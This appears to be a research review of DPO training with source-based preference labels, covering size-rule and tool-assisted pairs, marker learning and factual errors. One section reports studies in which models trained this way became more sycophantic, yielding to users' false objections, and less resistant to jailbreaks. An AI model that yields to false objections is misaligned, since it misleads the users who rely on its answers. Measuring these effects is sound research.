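In these studies, a student outgrows its labels when it can't easily predict their errors and already knows something about the property. Researchers also need a few clean labels, at least to check whether the student has improved on the rest. Almost all the evidence comes from classifiers and reward models, which score existing text, so applying it to DPO, where the policy learns to write the text, is an inference.

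The search rule only partly meets the first condition. Wrong dates that the policy can't recognize as wrong should largely average out, because nothing in the text distinguishes them from correct ones.

But the phrase "according to" is easy to recognize and predicts most of the labels, so it works much like the sentence that Burns and colleagues added to their prompts. The phrase may do more harm than that sentence, which a developer can delete from the prompt, because a policy trained with DPO learns to produce the phrase itself.

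The search data contain the kind of neighbors that Lang and colleagues describe. Pairs in which only the right answer has the phrase far outnumber pairs in which only the wrong answer does, so a policy that ignored the phrase would learn to prefer right answers. But the theorem applies only to a student that treats such neighbors alike, and the DPO loss rewards the policy for distinguishing them.

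Whether the policy knows enough to recognize the right answer depends on the question, which creates a problem for a search rule. The policy is most likely to recognize the right answer on easy questions, but most of those pairs are ties. The search tool improves accuracy most on obscure questions, where the policy is least able to tell which answer is correct. Rules that pair two weak models' answers to train a stronger one may have less of this problem, because the stronger policy may already recognize the better answer.

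The developer has to supply the clean labels. A few are enough to check whether the policy has learned correctness. On 50 test questions, the learner that responds to both features would get about 45 right, and the one that responds only to the phrase would get about 30 right.

Collecting clean labels for further training would take more work. Zhu and colleagues found that clean examples helped most when about half of them contradicted the weak labels, and that accuracy dropped substantially when more than 70% agreed. Under the search rule, only 6% of pairs have a wrong chosen answer and a right rejected one. If the finding holds for preference pairs, a developer who wants 25 such contradictions would have to check more than 400 pairs drawn at random.

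## Evidence on the rule "the larger model's answer wins"

Researchers have tested the size rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, more than any other source rule. It did as well as an expensive judge in one of the two main studies but hardly improved the models in the other.

### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The standard Tülu 3 data for this step come from much stronger models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scored the answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced the answers with pairs from two small models of the same family. These are average scores on eleven benchmarks:

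| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | – | – | 63.0 |

The best student finished about 6 points above the better of its two teachers. The lead of 0.4 over the judged data means little, since 63.4 is the best of five random seeds after a search over training settings. (The Tülu 3 developers also picked their model from several seeds.)

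More than a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers to open-ended requests and corrects for their length. The student's score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Style could explain some of that increase. It is a less likely explanation for the rise from 31.2 to 42.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, although the student may have learned to write out more of its working. Geng and colleagues read through the pairs and found some in which only the larger model had shown its reasoning.

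Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone improved the student only if those answers came from a stronger model. Training the student with DPO to prefer the 3B model's answers helped more than fine-tuning it on the 72B model's answers. *Olmo 3* reports the same contrast in a production model. Imitating Qwen3 32B's reasoning made the model worse, while preferring that reasoning to the 0.6B model's brought strong gains in math and code.

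Geng and colleagues tested whether the direction of the labels matters by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the score fell to 63.2 instead, so the gain depended on which answers were preferred. These effects are small, but no chosen answer in this test was better than what the 8B model could already write.

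When GPT-4o relabeled the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. Training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, close to the rule's 63.4. The score was higher with GPT-4o's labels on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions (62.4 against 57.7), but lower on AlpacaEval 2.

### How much the gap matters

Geng and colleagues next built 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5, and the delta was the difference between the two models' average scores. Students improved more as the delta grew, but the gains levelled off once it passed about 0.55 points.

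The student got worse when trained on two of the datasets, one that preferred the 72B model's answers to the 32B model's and one that preferred them to the 14B model's. During training on these pairs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both teachers are much stronger than the student, training mostly lowers the probability of good answers.

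Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tried the rule on Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model. Their weaker pairs came from s1-7B and s1-3B, two models trained to reason at length. On the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school math competition, s1-7B scores 18.5% and Nemotron-8B scores 61.0%. Training Nemotron-8B to prefer s1-7B's solutions to s1-3B's still improved it about as much as training it on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, with a checker choosing the correct ones. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate s1-7B's solutions made it worse.

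Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and tried six chosen models, up to Nemotron-49B. Stronger chosen models barely changed the student's math scores but steadily raised its science and coding scores, even though all the training problems were mathematical. A judge model rated how well each step of a solution followed from the last on a five-point scale, and the average gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 points to 2.08. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains outside math to this wider gap. They also note that even pairs with a wrong chosen answer and a right rejected one raised math scores a little.

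The rejected model stayed the same, though, so the chosen answers also got better whenever the gap widened, and either change could explain the gains. Pan and colleagues tested the two separately, using the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT as the student. They scored answers with a reward model and used the scores to choose the pairs. Better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical. They conclude that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines how well DPO works.

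The quality of the chosen answers can't be a strict ceiling on the student's score, because a student that learned to prefer Qwen 3B's answers scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, about double Qwen 3B's own 17.8. Pan and colleagues got about the same score, 36.5, with their best chosen answers. The density-ratio formula allows a student to outscore its teacher, because at small β the ideal policy overshoots the chosen source.

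The two sets of results may agree about the gap. If the smaller gaps in Pan and colleagues' tests were already past the point where gains level off, widening them further would add little. The results differ on how good the chosen answers need to be. Geng and colleagues found that quality mattered until the model that wrote the chosen answers reached the student's level, and mattered little beyond that.

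The source of the rejected answers may explain some of the difference. Pan and colleagues prove that if the rejected answers keep coming from the policy as it trains, DPO at small β comes close to imitating the chosen answers. In their test on one dataset, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2. A policy trained this way needs good chosen answers because it is effectively imitating them. Under the size rule, the rejected answers come from a separate, weaker model, and the policy can learn from the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

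### Why the difference between two teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the right answer is yes or no. A model is a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between it and the true direction, $\theta^*$. If the cosine of that angle is α, the error rate is $\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, so α = 0.81 means 80% accuracy.

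Two teachers answer each question, and training makes the student favor the better teacher's answer over the worse one's. If the teachers agree, the pair has no effect. On average, each step moves the student along $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$, the better teacher's direction minus the worse one's, with both scaled to length one. Errors that the two teachers share cancel in this subtraction. The errors that remain do harm if they resemble the student's own. The student improves at first exactly when

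$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle > 0.$$

Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The vector $e_0$ is the student's error, meaning the part of its direction perpendicular to the truth, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of $v$. The first term of κ is the useful signal from the teachers' difference in accuracy. The second term grows as the teachers' remaining errors line up with the student's.

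For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the useful signal is 0.096. If the teachers' errors point in random directions and $d$ is 2,000, the harmful term is typically about 0.013, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

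In this example, however, when the errors are exactly perpendicular, stopping training at the best possible point raises the student's accuracy only from 80.0% to 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along $v$ and its accuracy drops to 57%, below both teachers. The theorem therefore explains why the student can learn in the right direction, but not why the benchmark gains are so large.

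Its assumption of random errors is also doubtful for language models, which learn from much of the same text. In the example, a correlation of 0.16 between the student's error and the teachers' remaining errors is enough to make κ zero.

A more basic difference is that the theorem's answers have no style, so a pair cancels when both teachers say yes. Two language models can both answer correctly and still write different texts, and DPO trains the policy on whatever differs between them.

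### Other differences the student learns

Geng and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows how strongly DPO can act on style. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with bold section headings, varied the exact number of headings, and trained the same model on the results:

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
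| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 3 | 6.1 |

After learning to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the model put nearly every word in bold. No training answer had more than three headings, so the model extended the difference far beyond either source. Geng and colleagues treated the number of headings as the quality to improve, and by that definition the training worked very well. But if headings only mark which source an answer came from, the result is a concern, because DPO amplified a pure style difference even more than it amplified the differences in ability elsewhere in the study. However, style was the only consistent difference between the answers in this experiment.

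The size rule can also reduce safety if the larger model is less safe. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than the 1.5B model to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). Training on pairs of their answers lowered the student's average resistance to jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7, while training on the judged Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. The difference between the two Qwen models is probably only part of the reason, because the student's resistance also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pair, where the larger model is more resistant. Geng and colleagues think the Tülu 3 prompts also contributed.

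Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an unwanted trait that wasn't visible in the pairs. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted a model as sycophantic if it switched to a wrong one. Qwen3-32B did this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. *Olmo 3* used these two models for its size-rule pairs.

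The 7B Olmo 3 chat model gave in to false objections 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Blank and colleagues then retrained it on parts of the data. Training on the size-rule pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs produced 0.6%. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the original increase. Only 4% of the conversations in the data have more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. The chosen answer doesn't give in to a false objection in any of those 11.

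Blank and colleagues also trained 15 students on pairs from different teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. They chose this measure because the reward that best fits source labels is the log density ratio. The sycophancy ratio only loosely approximates that reward, since hardly any training prompt gives a teacher the chance to be sycophantic. Larger models also tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so the correlation doesn't show whether students learn sycophancy separately from greater ability or along with it.

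The reversal experiment is stronger evidence because only the labels changed. The students learned more than quality from Qwen3-32B's answers, which a developer who measured only math and coding would have missed.

### When a single pair of models fails

Curci and colleagues argue that such side effects can outweigh what the rule is meant to teach. Their measure depends only on the gap between the two sources' rates. By that measure, the phrase "according to" predicts 89% of the labels in the search example, while correctness predicts only 65%.

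In real size-rule pairs, correctness can predict the label even less well. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen 2.5 3B is right 77.7% of the time and the 1.5B model 66.2%. On such problems, correctness alone would predict the label only 56% of the time. Any habit whose frequency differs between the two models by more than about 12 percentage points would predict it better.

To test the rule, Curci and colleagues took a dataset built for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters. A judge had ranked answers from many models to make the original pairs. They kept the prompts, generated new answers from one pair of models at a time and labelled the larger model's answer chosen. The last column gives the average change on four benchmarks after DPO:

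| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer longer | Median length difference (characters) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, judged | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |

The five single pairs averaged a change of −0.14 points, so the rule did not improve this student overall. The results were similar for six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The judged data raised their averages by 0.5 to 3.8 points, while pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B changed them by −3.0 to +1.6 points.

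Differences in answer length don't explain these results. The two OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length gap and did worse than the Qwen3 pairs, which had a large one. Curci and colleagues also used a version of the DPO loss that divides each answer's log ratio by its number of tokens, which weakens the incentive to write long answers.

They therefore looked at formatting. The formatting classifiers described earlier used eleven features, such as numbered lists and the symbols that mark a final answer, and scored 83% and 100% on GSM8K answers from two pairs of models. The answers from one pair, both OLMo 2 models, hardly differed in length, so removing a length gap can leave other strong markers behind.

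The sampling settings probably made these markers better predictors of the label. The researchers used a temperature of 0.2, which raises each token's probability to the fifth power and rescales the results. A model that would normally open with a heading 70% of the time then does so 98.6% of the time. They also kept only the most probable tokens up to a total of 90%, which removes the alternative. If one model would normally open with a heading 70% of the time and the other 30%, the first now always does and the second never does, so headings predict all of the labels instead of 70%.

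Not every formatting difference is spurious, though. Curci and colleagues argue that a marker required by the task would appear in both answers, so it wouldn't help a classifier tell them apart. But a small model may forget the required format, in which case using it correctly is part of a better answer.

They also found that, during training, the policy came to rank the pairs in the labelled order more often with single-pair data than with the judged data, a difference of about 27%, even though it gained less on benchmarks. This is consistent with the policy learning markers but doesn't prove it, because a source rule's labels can be easier to predict for other reasons. A judge sometimes contradicts itself or chooses between two nearly equal answers, and a wide gap in real quality would also make the order easier to learn.

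None of these tests removes a marker to see whether the student then improves. Curci and colleagues considered that impractical for such varied data, where the relevant habits differ between math, code and chat, and nobody has a full list of them.

### More models on each side

Instead, they tested a prediction. If markers come from the habits of two particular models, then drawing the answers from more models should weaken them. With a pool, the accuracy of a marker depends on its gap averaged over all the pairs:

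$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p_f(\text{chosen model}) - p_f(\text{rejected model})\,]\,\big|.$$

Here $p_f$ is a model's rate of using feature $f$. If one chosen model likes headings and another avoids them, their habits partly cancel.

Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on instruction following, math and code, since size is a poor guide to quality across families. Each pair took its answers from two different tiers, and the higher tier won. The table gives average changes over seven benchmarks:

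| Student | Average single pair | Nine models, no judge | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Pooling closed a little over a third of the gap to the judged data for the first two students and about a sixth for Qwen1.5-4B. It didn't help Mistral. Most of the benefit was in following instructions. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points on the instruction-following benchmark but lost almost a point, on average, on the other six.

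The pool's design limits how much it could have helped. Middle-tier models wrote the chosen answer in about a third of the pairs and the rejected answer in another third, so their habits cancelled out. Top-tier answers were always chosen and bottom-tier answers always rejected, so about two-thirds of the average difference in habits between those tiers stayed in the data. If the top tier used headings 80% of the time and the bottom tier 30%, headings would still predict 67% of the labels, compared with 75% for a single pair of models with those rates.

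Curci and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can't remove habits that stronger models share. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, chosen answers will be longer however many models contribute. The search rule has the same problem. If a developer runs ten models with and without a search tool, and all of them write "according to" after a search, the phrase will predict the label as well as it would with one model.

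The marker explanation predicts this result, but the support is modest. Changing the pool also changed the quality of the answers and the size of the delta, so the improvement may not have come from weaker markers.

### Weighing the two studies

The closest comparison comes from the OLMo 2 family. Geng and colleagues repeated their main experiment with the 7B model, using prompts from its own preference dataset, and Curci and colleagues used the 1B model. Both studies also tested four of the same skills: math at two levels, instruction following and truthfulness. These are the average gains on those four:

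| Student | Size-rule pairs | Judged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT (Geng and colleagues) | +6.1 | +7.0 |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT (Curci and colleagues) | −0.1 | +4.8 |

This rules out some simple explanations. AlpacaEval 2 isn't among the four, so the success of the rule on the 7B model doesn't depend on a judge's taste in style. Nor can choosing the best of several runs plausibly turn no gain into one of 6 points. Both studies used the length-adjusted loss with β at 5 or 10. (With 700-token answers, 5 corresponds to about 0.007 in the ordinary loss, which leaves a lot of room for overshooting.)

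Low-temperature sampling doesn't fully explain the conflict either. The Llama answers in the study by Geng and colleagues came from greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable token. This makes a model's usual patterns even more consistent than sampling at a temperature of 0.2 does, yet training on those pairs still raised the Tülu student's score by 3.9 points.

The choice of teachers may matter more. Curci and colleagues never tried Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that worked best in the earlier study. In three of their five pairs, even the rejected model was better than the 1B student. On GSM8K, OLMo 2 1B Instruct scores 67% and Gemma 2 9B scores 80%, compared with 52% for the student. Those three pairs gave the negative results, similar to the harm from pairing Qwen 72B with 32B or 14B. But OLMo 2 32B over 1B was the best of the five pairs for another student, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct,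 which scores 53%.

Data cleaning also differed. In the pairs from Qwen 2.5, the rejected answers were longer than the preferred ones, averaging 777 tokens against 709. Geng and colleagues think this is because the smaller model sometimes repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that reached the limit, which is sensible but may have removed some of the clearest examples of bad answers.

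The two studies also started from different kinds of students. Most in the less favorable study were finished chat models, which had less to gain. For the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters, even the judged data added only 0.5 to 1.8 points. Some of the worst results may also reflect training settings. Curci and colleagues found that training on size-rule pairs often severely damaged models at higher learning rates, and they added lower rates only after the first experiments. Neither point explains the failure on OLMo2-1B-SFT, which was not a finished chat model and gained nearly 5 points from the judged data.

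The relabelling test doesn't establish that markers are harmless, even though GPT-4o's labels did no better than the rule's, because both sets of labels apply to the same answers from the same two models. If GPT-4o's disagreements with the rule are unrelated to a given marker, its labels preserve 61% of that marker's advantage. A phrase that predicts the source 89% of the time would still predict the judge's label 74% of the time. The test therefore shows that a judge adds little once a developer has chosen two models, but not whether answers from more models would have worked better.

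The evidence that the rule can teach real ability is strong, since it improved math scores in several model families and a production team relied on it. The evidence that the rule also passes on other differences between the teachers is strong too, because reversing the labels in the heading and sycophancy experiments reversed the effect. It is much less certain that markers caused the failures on smaller models. Smaller students may recognize good answers less reliably, or the teachers may have been a poor match for them.

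### An experiment that could settle it

An easy first step would be to swap the training pairs, training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B pairs and Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the pairs that failed. If the 1B student learns nothing from either set, the student is more likely the cause. If the pairs that failed also fail on the larger student, the problem more likely lies with the teachers.

To find out whether markers are responsible, someone would then have to change them directly. An editing model could rewrite every answer in one of two formats, such as headings and lists or plain paragraphs, without changing the content. In one version of the dataset, all the chosen answers would get the first format and all the rejected answers the second. In the other version, each answer would get one of the two formats at random. Both versions would have the same teachers, labels, facts, reasoning and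 editing model, so only the link between format and label would differ.

If the student improved much more on the coin-toss version, format differences would be keeping it from learning about quality. If both versions gave the same benchmark scores, formatting would be an unlikely explanation for the poor results, even if a classifier could detect it. The experiment should include both students, several seeds and a judged set of rewritten answers for comparison. It should also check that the editing model hadn't corrected the weaker teacher's mistakes, since that would shrink the delta.

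## Evidence on the rule "the tool-assisted answer wins"

Under the size rule, the student may already have the ability that separates its two teachers. A policy that learns from search-assisted answers and then has to work without search is in a harder position, because the better answers came from pages it will never see. For the rule to work there, four things have to be true:

1. Answers written with the tool are right more often.
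2. DPO strengthens whatever sets the chosen answers apart.
3. What sets them apart is correctness.
4. The policy can produce that correctness without the tool.

The experiments on bold headings and sycophancy support the claim about DPO. The evidence on the other three is mixed and depends heavily on what the tool does.

### How much better tool-assisted answers are

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven commercial models competition math problems for which running Python helps but isn't enough. With a code interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. The change ranged from a gain of 19.3 points for o4-mini to a loss of 1.3 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the measure that Curci and colleagues use, the average gap of 5.5 points means correctness predicts the rule's label 53% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

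The answers also differed in ways that a developer wouldn't want to teach. Among problems with correct final answers, the solutions written with code left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solution (48.8% against 46.2%). A judge model preferred the solutions written without code for five of the seven models. In one example, a model found a minimum by trying numbers when it had code and derived it when it didn't, and the rule would pick the trial-and-error solution.

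On easy questions, tools can make answers worse. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, split the GSM8K school math problems by whether a model solved them at least half the time without a tool. For six frontier models, access to Python raised average accuracy on the harder group from 16% to 46% and lowered it on the easier group from 93% to 86%. Sorting problems by the no-tool results probably exaggerates both changes, since lucky successes end up in the easier group. But luck can't explain why Llama 3.2 3B got worse on both groups. For that model, the rule would pick a wrong answer over a right one more often than the reverse.

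Offering a model a tool can also make its answers worse. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions without a tool, then again with a related tool that couldn't answer them. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%, and the models often failed without calling the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but when offered a weather lookup, it said it could only provide weather information. A source rule would label that reply chosen over the correct one. Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were hardly affected.

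### The retrieval test in *FLAME*

The most direct test of the whole argument is the pilot study in *FLAME* (Lin et al., 2024). It used Llama-2 7B, which is small and old by current standards, and one task, writing biographies. For each of 495 people, the model wrote ten biographies from memory and ten with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. Lin and colleagues then tested the trained models on 183 other people, without retrieval. An automatic scorer split each biography into single claims and checked them, and the factual score is the percentage that are correct.

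| Model | Factual score | Correct claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained model with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| …then DPO on its own, ranked by factual score | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| …then DPO, retrieval preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

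Retrieval made the biographies more accurate, raising the score from 39.1 to 55.4. But training the model with DPO to prefer the retrieval-assisted biographies lowered its score by 12.2 points to 23.5, with 34.9 errors per biography. DPO on the model's own biographies, ranked by factual score, raised the score by 3.7 points. The two DPO runs started from different models, so each is compared with the row above it in the table.

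The model trained on retrieval pairs also made more claims than either of its sources, about 48 per biography compared with 36 from memory and 35 with retrieval. During DPO, the average number of correct claims per biography hardly changed, but the average number of errors rose by 11.

Some overshooting is to be expected here, because the reference policy had already learned from the retrieval biographies.

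### Two explanations for the extra errors

Retrieval brings in information that the model doesn't have, and Lin and colleagues suggest that training on the resulting text encourages the model to write about things it doesn't know.

The other explanation is marker learning. Text written from sources tends to contain many names and dates, stated without hedging. The policy may have copied that style without having the facts, like the learner in the search example that picks up "according to" but gains no accuracy.

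In the pilot study, ordinary fine-tuning on the retrieval biographies exposed the model to the same unfamiliar facts but left it only 2.2 points behind the model fine-tuned on its own biographies. DPO did much more damage, which suggests that the contrast between the two sources mattered as well as the new facts. The number of claims can't have been what marked the preferred answers, because the retrieval biographies had slightly fewer. If the policy copied a style, it was something subtler, such as exact dates or a confident tone, and the extra false claims were a side effect.

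DPO learns from differences in how much content answers contain. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the preferred answer in each pair is the one with the higher share of correct facts. More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so the model trained with DPO learned to write much shorter answers. The team therefore allowed only small length differences within a pair.

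### What training on unfamiliar facts does

Most research on unfamiliar facts uses supervised fine-tuning on short questions and answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with what they already know. As they learn the new facts, their tendency to give false answers rises linearly. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged a model's knowledge of people it had learned about earlier. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly helped.

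In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. In the main experiment, accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. A penalty for drifting from the model's earlier predictions reduced the drop to about 2 points.

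To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country each of many made-up places belongs to. Some places had names spliced together from real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. After learning a million spliced names, the model scored 39 points lower on facts it had known, while random identifiers never lowered its score by more than 4 points. They conclude that new facts do harm mainly by interfering with similar old ones. They consider it less likely that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer.

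That conclusion may not carry over to biographies. The model could answer the test questions before training, so a new habit of guessing would do little damage. The people in *FLAME* ranged from famous to obscure, and guessing about the obscure ones would produce roughly what Lin and colleagues saw, a steady number of correct claims and many more false ones. Lin and colleagues also list a learning rate one-fiftieth of the one that Kaplan and colleagues used, so their policy probably memorized few of the new facts.

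Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, come closer to the *FLAME* case. They found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in the unfamiliar examples it was trained on. If those answers are "I don't know", the model learns to give that answer instead. Confident biographies of people the model doesn't know would therefore teach it to write confidently about other people it doesn't know. If so, both explanations are partly right, because the damage comes from combining a confident manner with unfamiliar subjects.

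### How to tell the explanations apart

Two new sets of pairs would help separate the effect of the new facts in retrieval biographies from the effect of their style. In the first set, the model would write every biography from memory, and an editing model would rephrase the chosen ones in the tone and layout of the retrieval biographies without changing any claim. In the second, the chosen biographies would contain new facts from retrieval, but the editing model would give both biographies in each pair the same number of claims, level of detail and amount of hedging.

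If the first set raised the error count, markers alone would be enough to cause the damage, and if the second did, unfamiliar facts alone would be enough. If neither set did much harm but the original pairs still did, the damage would require both, as Kang and colleagues' results suggest. Every run should start from the same model, unlike in the pilot study.

Another check would take less work because it uses the original pairs. A researcher could sample repeatedly from the model without retrieval to find out which facts in each retrieval biography it can already state correctly, then train only on pairs where it can state nearly all of them. Most of the damage should disappear if unfamiliar facts cause it. If the policy is instead copying a confident style, it should still write too confidently about people whose facts it can't state correctly.

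### What a policy can keep once the tool is gone

Even a policy that ignored all markers couldn't learn everything a tool adds. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies students that learn from a teacher with extra information. Under a standard training loss, a student can at best match the teacher's output averaged over all the extra information the teacher might have had. For a treaty the policy has learned nothing about, that average is a spread of plausible years, each stated as confidently as a search result. A policy that matches it will give an exact year and usually get it wrong. Training can teach the policy the years of treaties in the dataset, but this doesn't help it date other treaties.

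*PAST* (2026) proves that a student may learn nothing from a perfect teacher. In its example, the task is to write a string of identical bits, and the student initially chooses each bit by a fair coin toss. With ten bits, it succeeds in one of every 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's attempt and repeats that bit from the beginning, so it always succeeds. The student can't see the last bit in advance, and without it, each of the teacher's bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Training changes nothing because the student already writes 0 and 1 with equal probability.

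The extra information can make a student worse. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), describes an experiment where reasoning models' scores fell by up to 17% in relative terms after the models learned from better-informed teachers. According to the review, information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. *DOPD* (2026) reports small early gains and then a decline when only the teacher or only the student had the extra information.

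Some tools add computation instead of information. The answer to a multiplication problem follows from the question, so a model can in principle learn to work it out without a calculator. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction with a model that answers questions about images. A zoom tool adds only computation if the relevant detail survives in the version the model receives, but it adds information if the detail exists only in the full-resolution original.

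Cui and colleagues trained one copy of the model with tools and another without. They then tested both without tools and measured the share of questions that only the tool-trained copy could answer. When the detail was available to the model, that share peaked at 19% and ended at 14%. When it wasn't, the share stayed near 2%, which is within noise. Giving the model higher-resolution images removed most of the difference.

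A search tool mostly gives the model information it lacks, except perhaps when it returns facts the model half remembers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* concludes that fine-tuning mainly teaches models to use knowledge from pretraining more efficiently, and training on pairs where the preferred answer used search might do the same.

Tools that compute don't guarantee success either. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on solutions in which a larger model ran Python as it worked. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy without Python on a set of hard competition problems fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It kept writing programs, made up their outputs and often reached the length limit before it had an answer. Mixing in solutions written without tools brought accuracy back to 49.0%.

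The form of the training text also matters. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialCLI*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about the positions of objects in images, with tools that measure things like depth:

| Training text | Score without tools | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| Transcripts with tool calls | 42.2 | 89.0 |
| Final answers only | 52.7 | 52.1 |
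| Tool results written out as reasoning | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| Transcripts and written-out reasoning | 72.7 | 91.3 |

Without tools, the model did best after training on text that explained what the tools had found and how the answer followed from it. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) takes a similar approach to math, rewriting tool calls as plain-language steps so small models can work without the tool. The finished answers in the search example are closer to the row for final answers only.

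*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that running code lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve with text alone, for example by checking a large number of cases. If a rule prefers such solutions, DPO would train a policy without tools toward results it can't reproduce.

These newer experiments on code and images use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so they show whether a model keeps an ability without the tool but don't test a source rule with DPO. Still, the made-up program outputs that Cheng and colleagues found look a lot like the made-up facts in *FLAME*.

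### When the policy keeps the tool

The rule is much more promising if the policy still has the tool after deployment. The policy can then look up when the treaty was signed and report the result, instead of having to recall the date. If the chosen answers in the training data include the search call, the call identifies the preferred answer in every pair, and DPO will teach the policy to make it. In the search example, a policy that always searches is right 90% of the time, whatever else it has learned.

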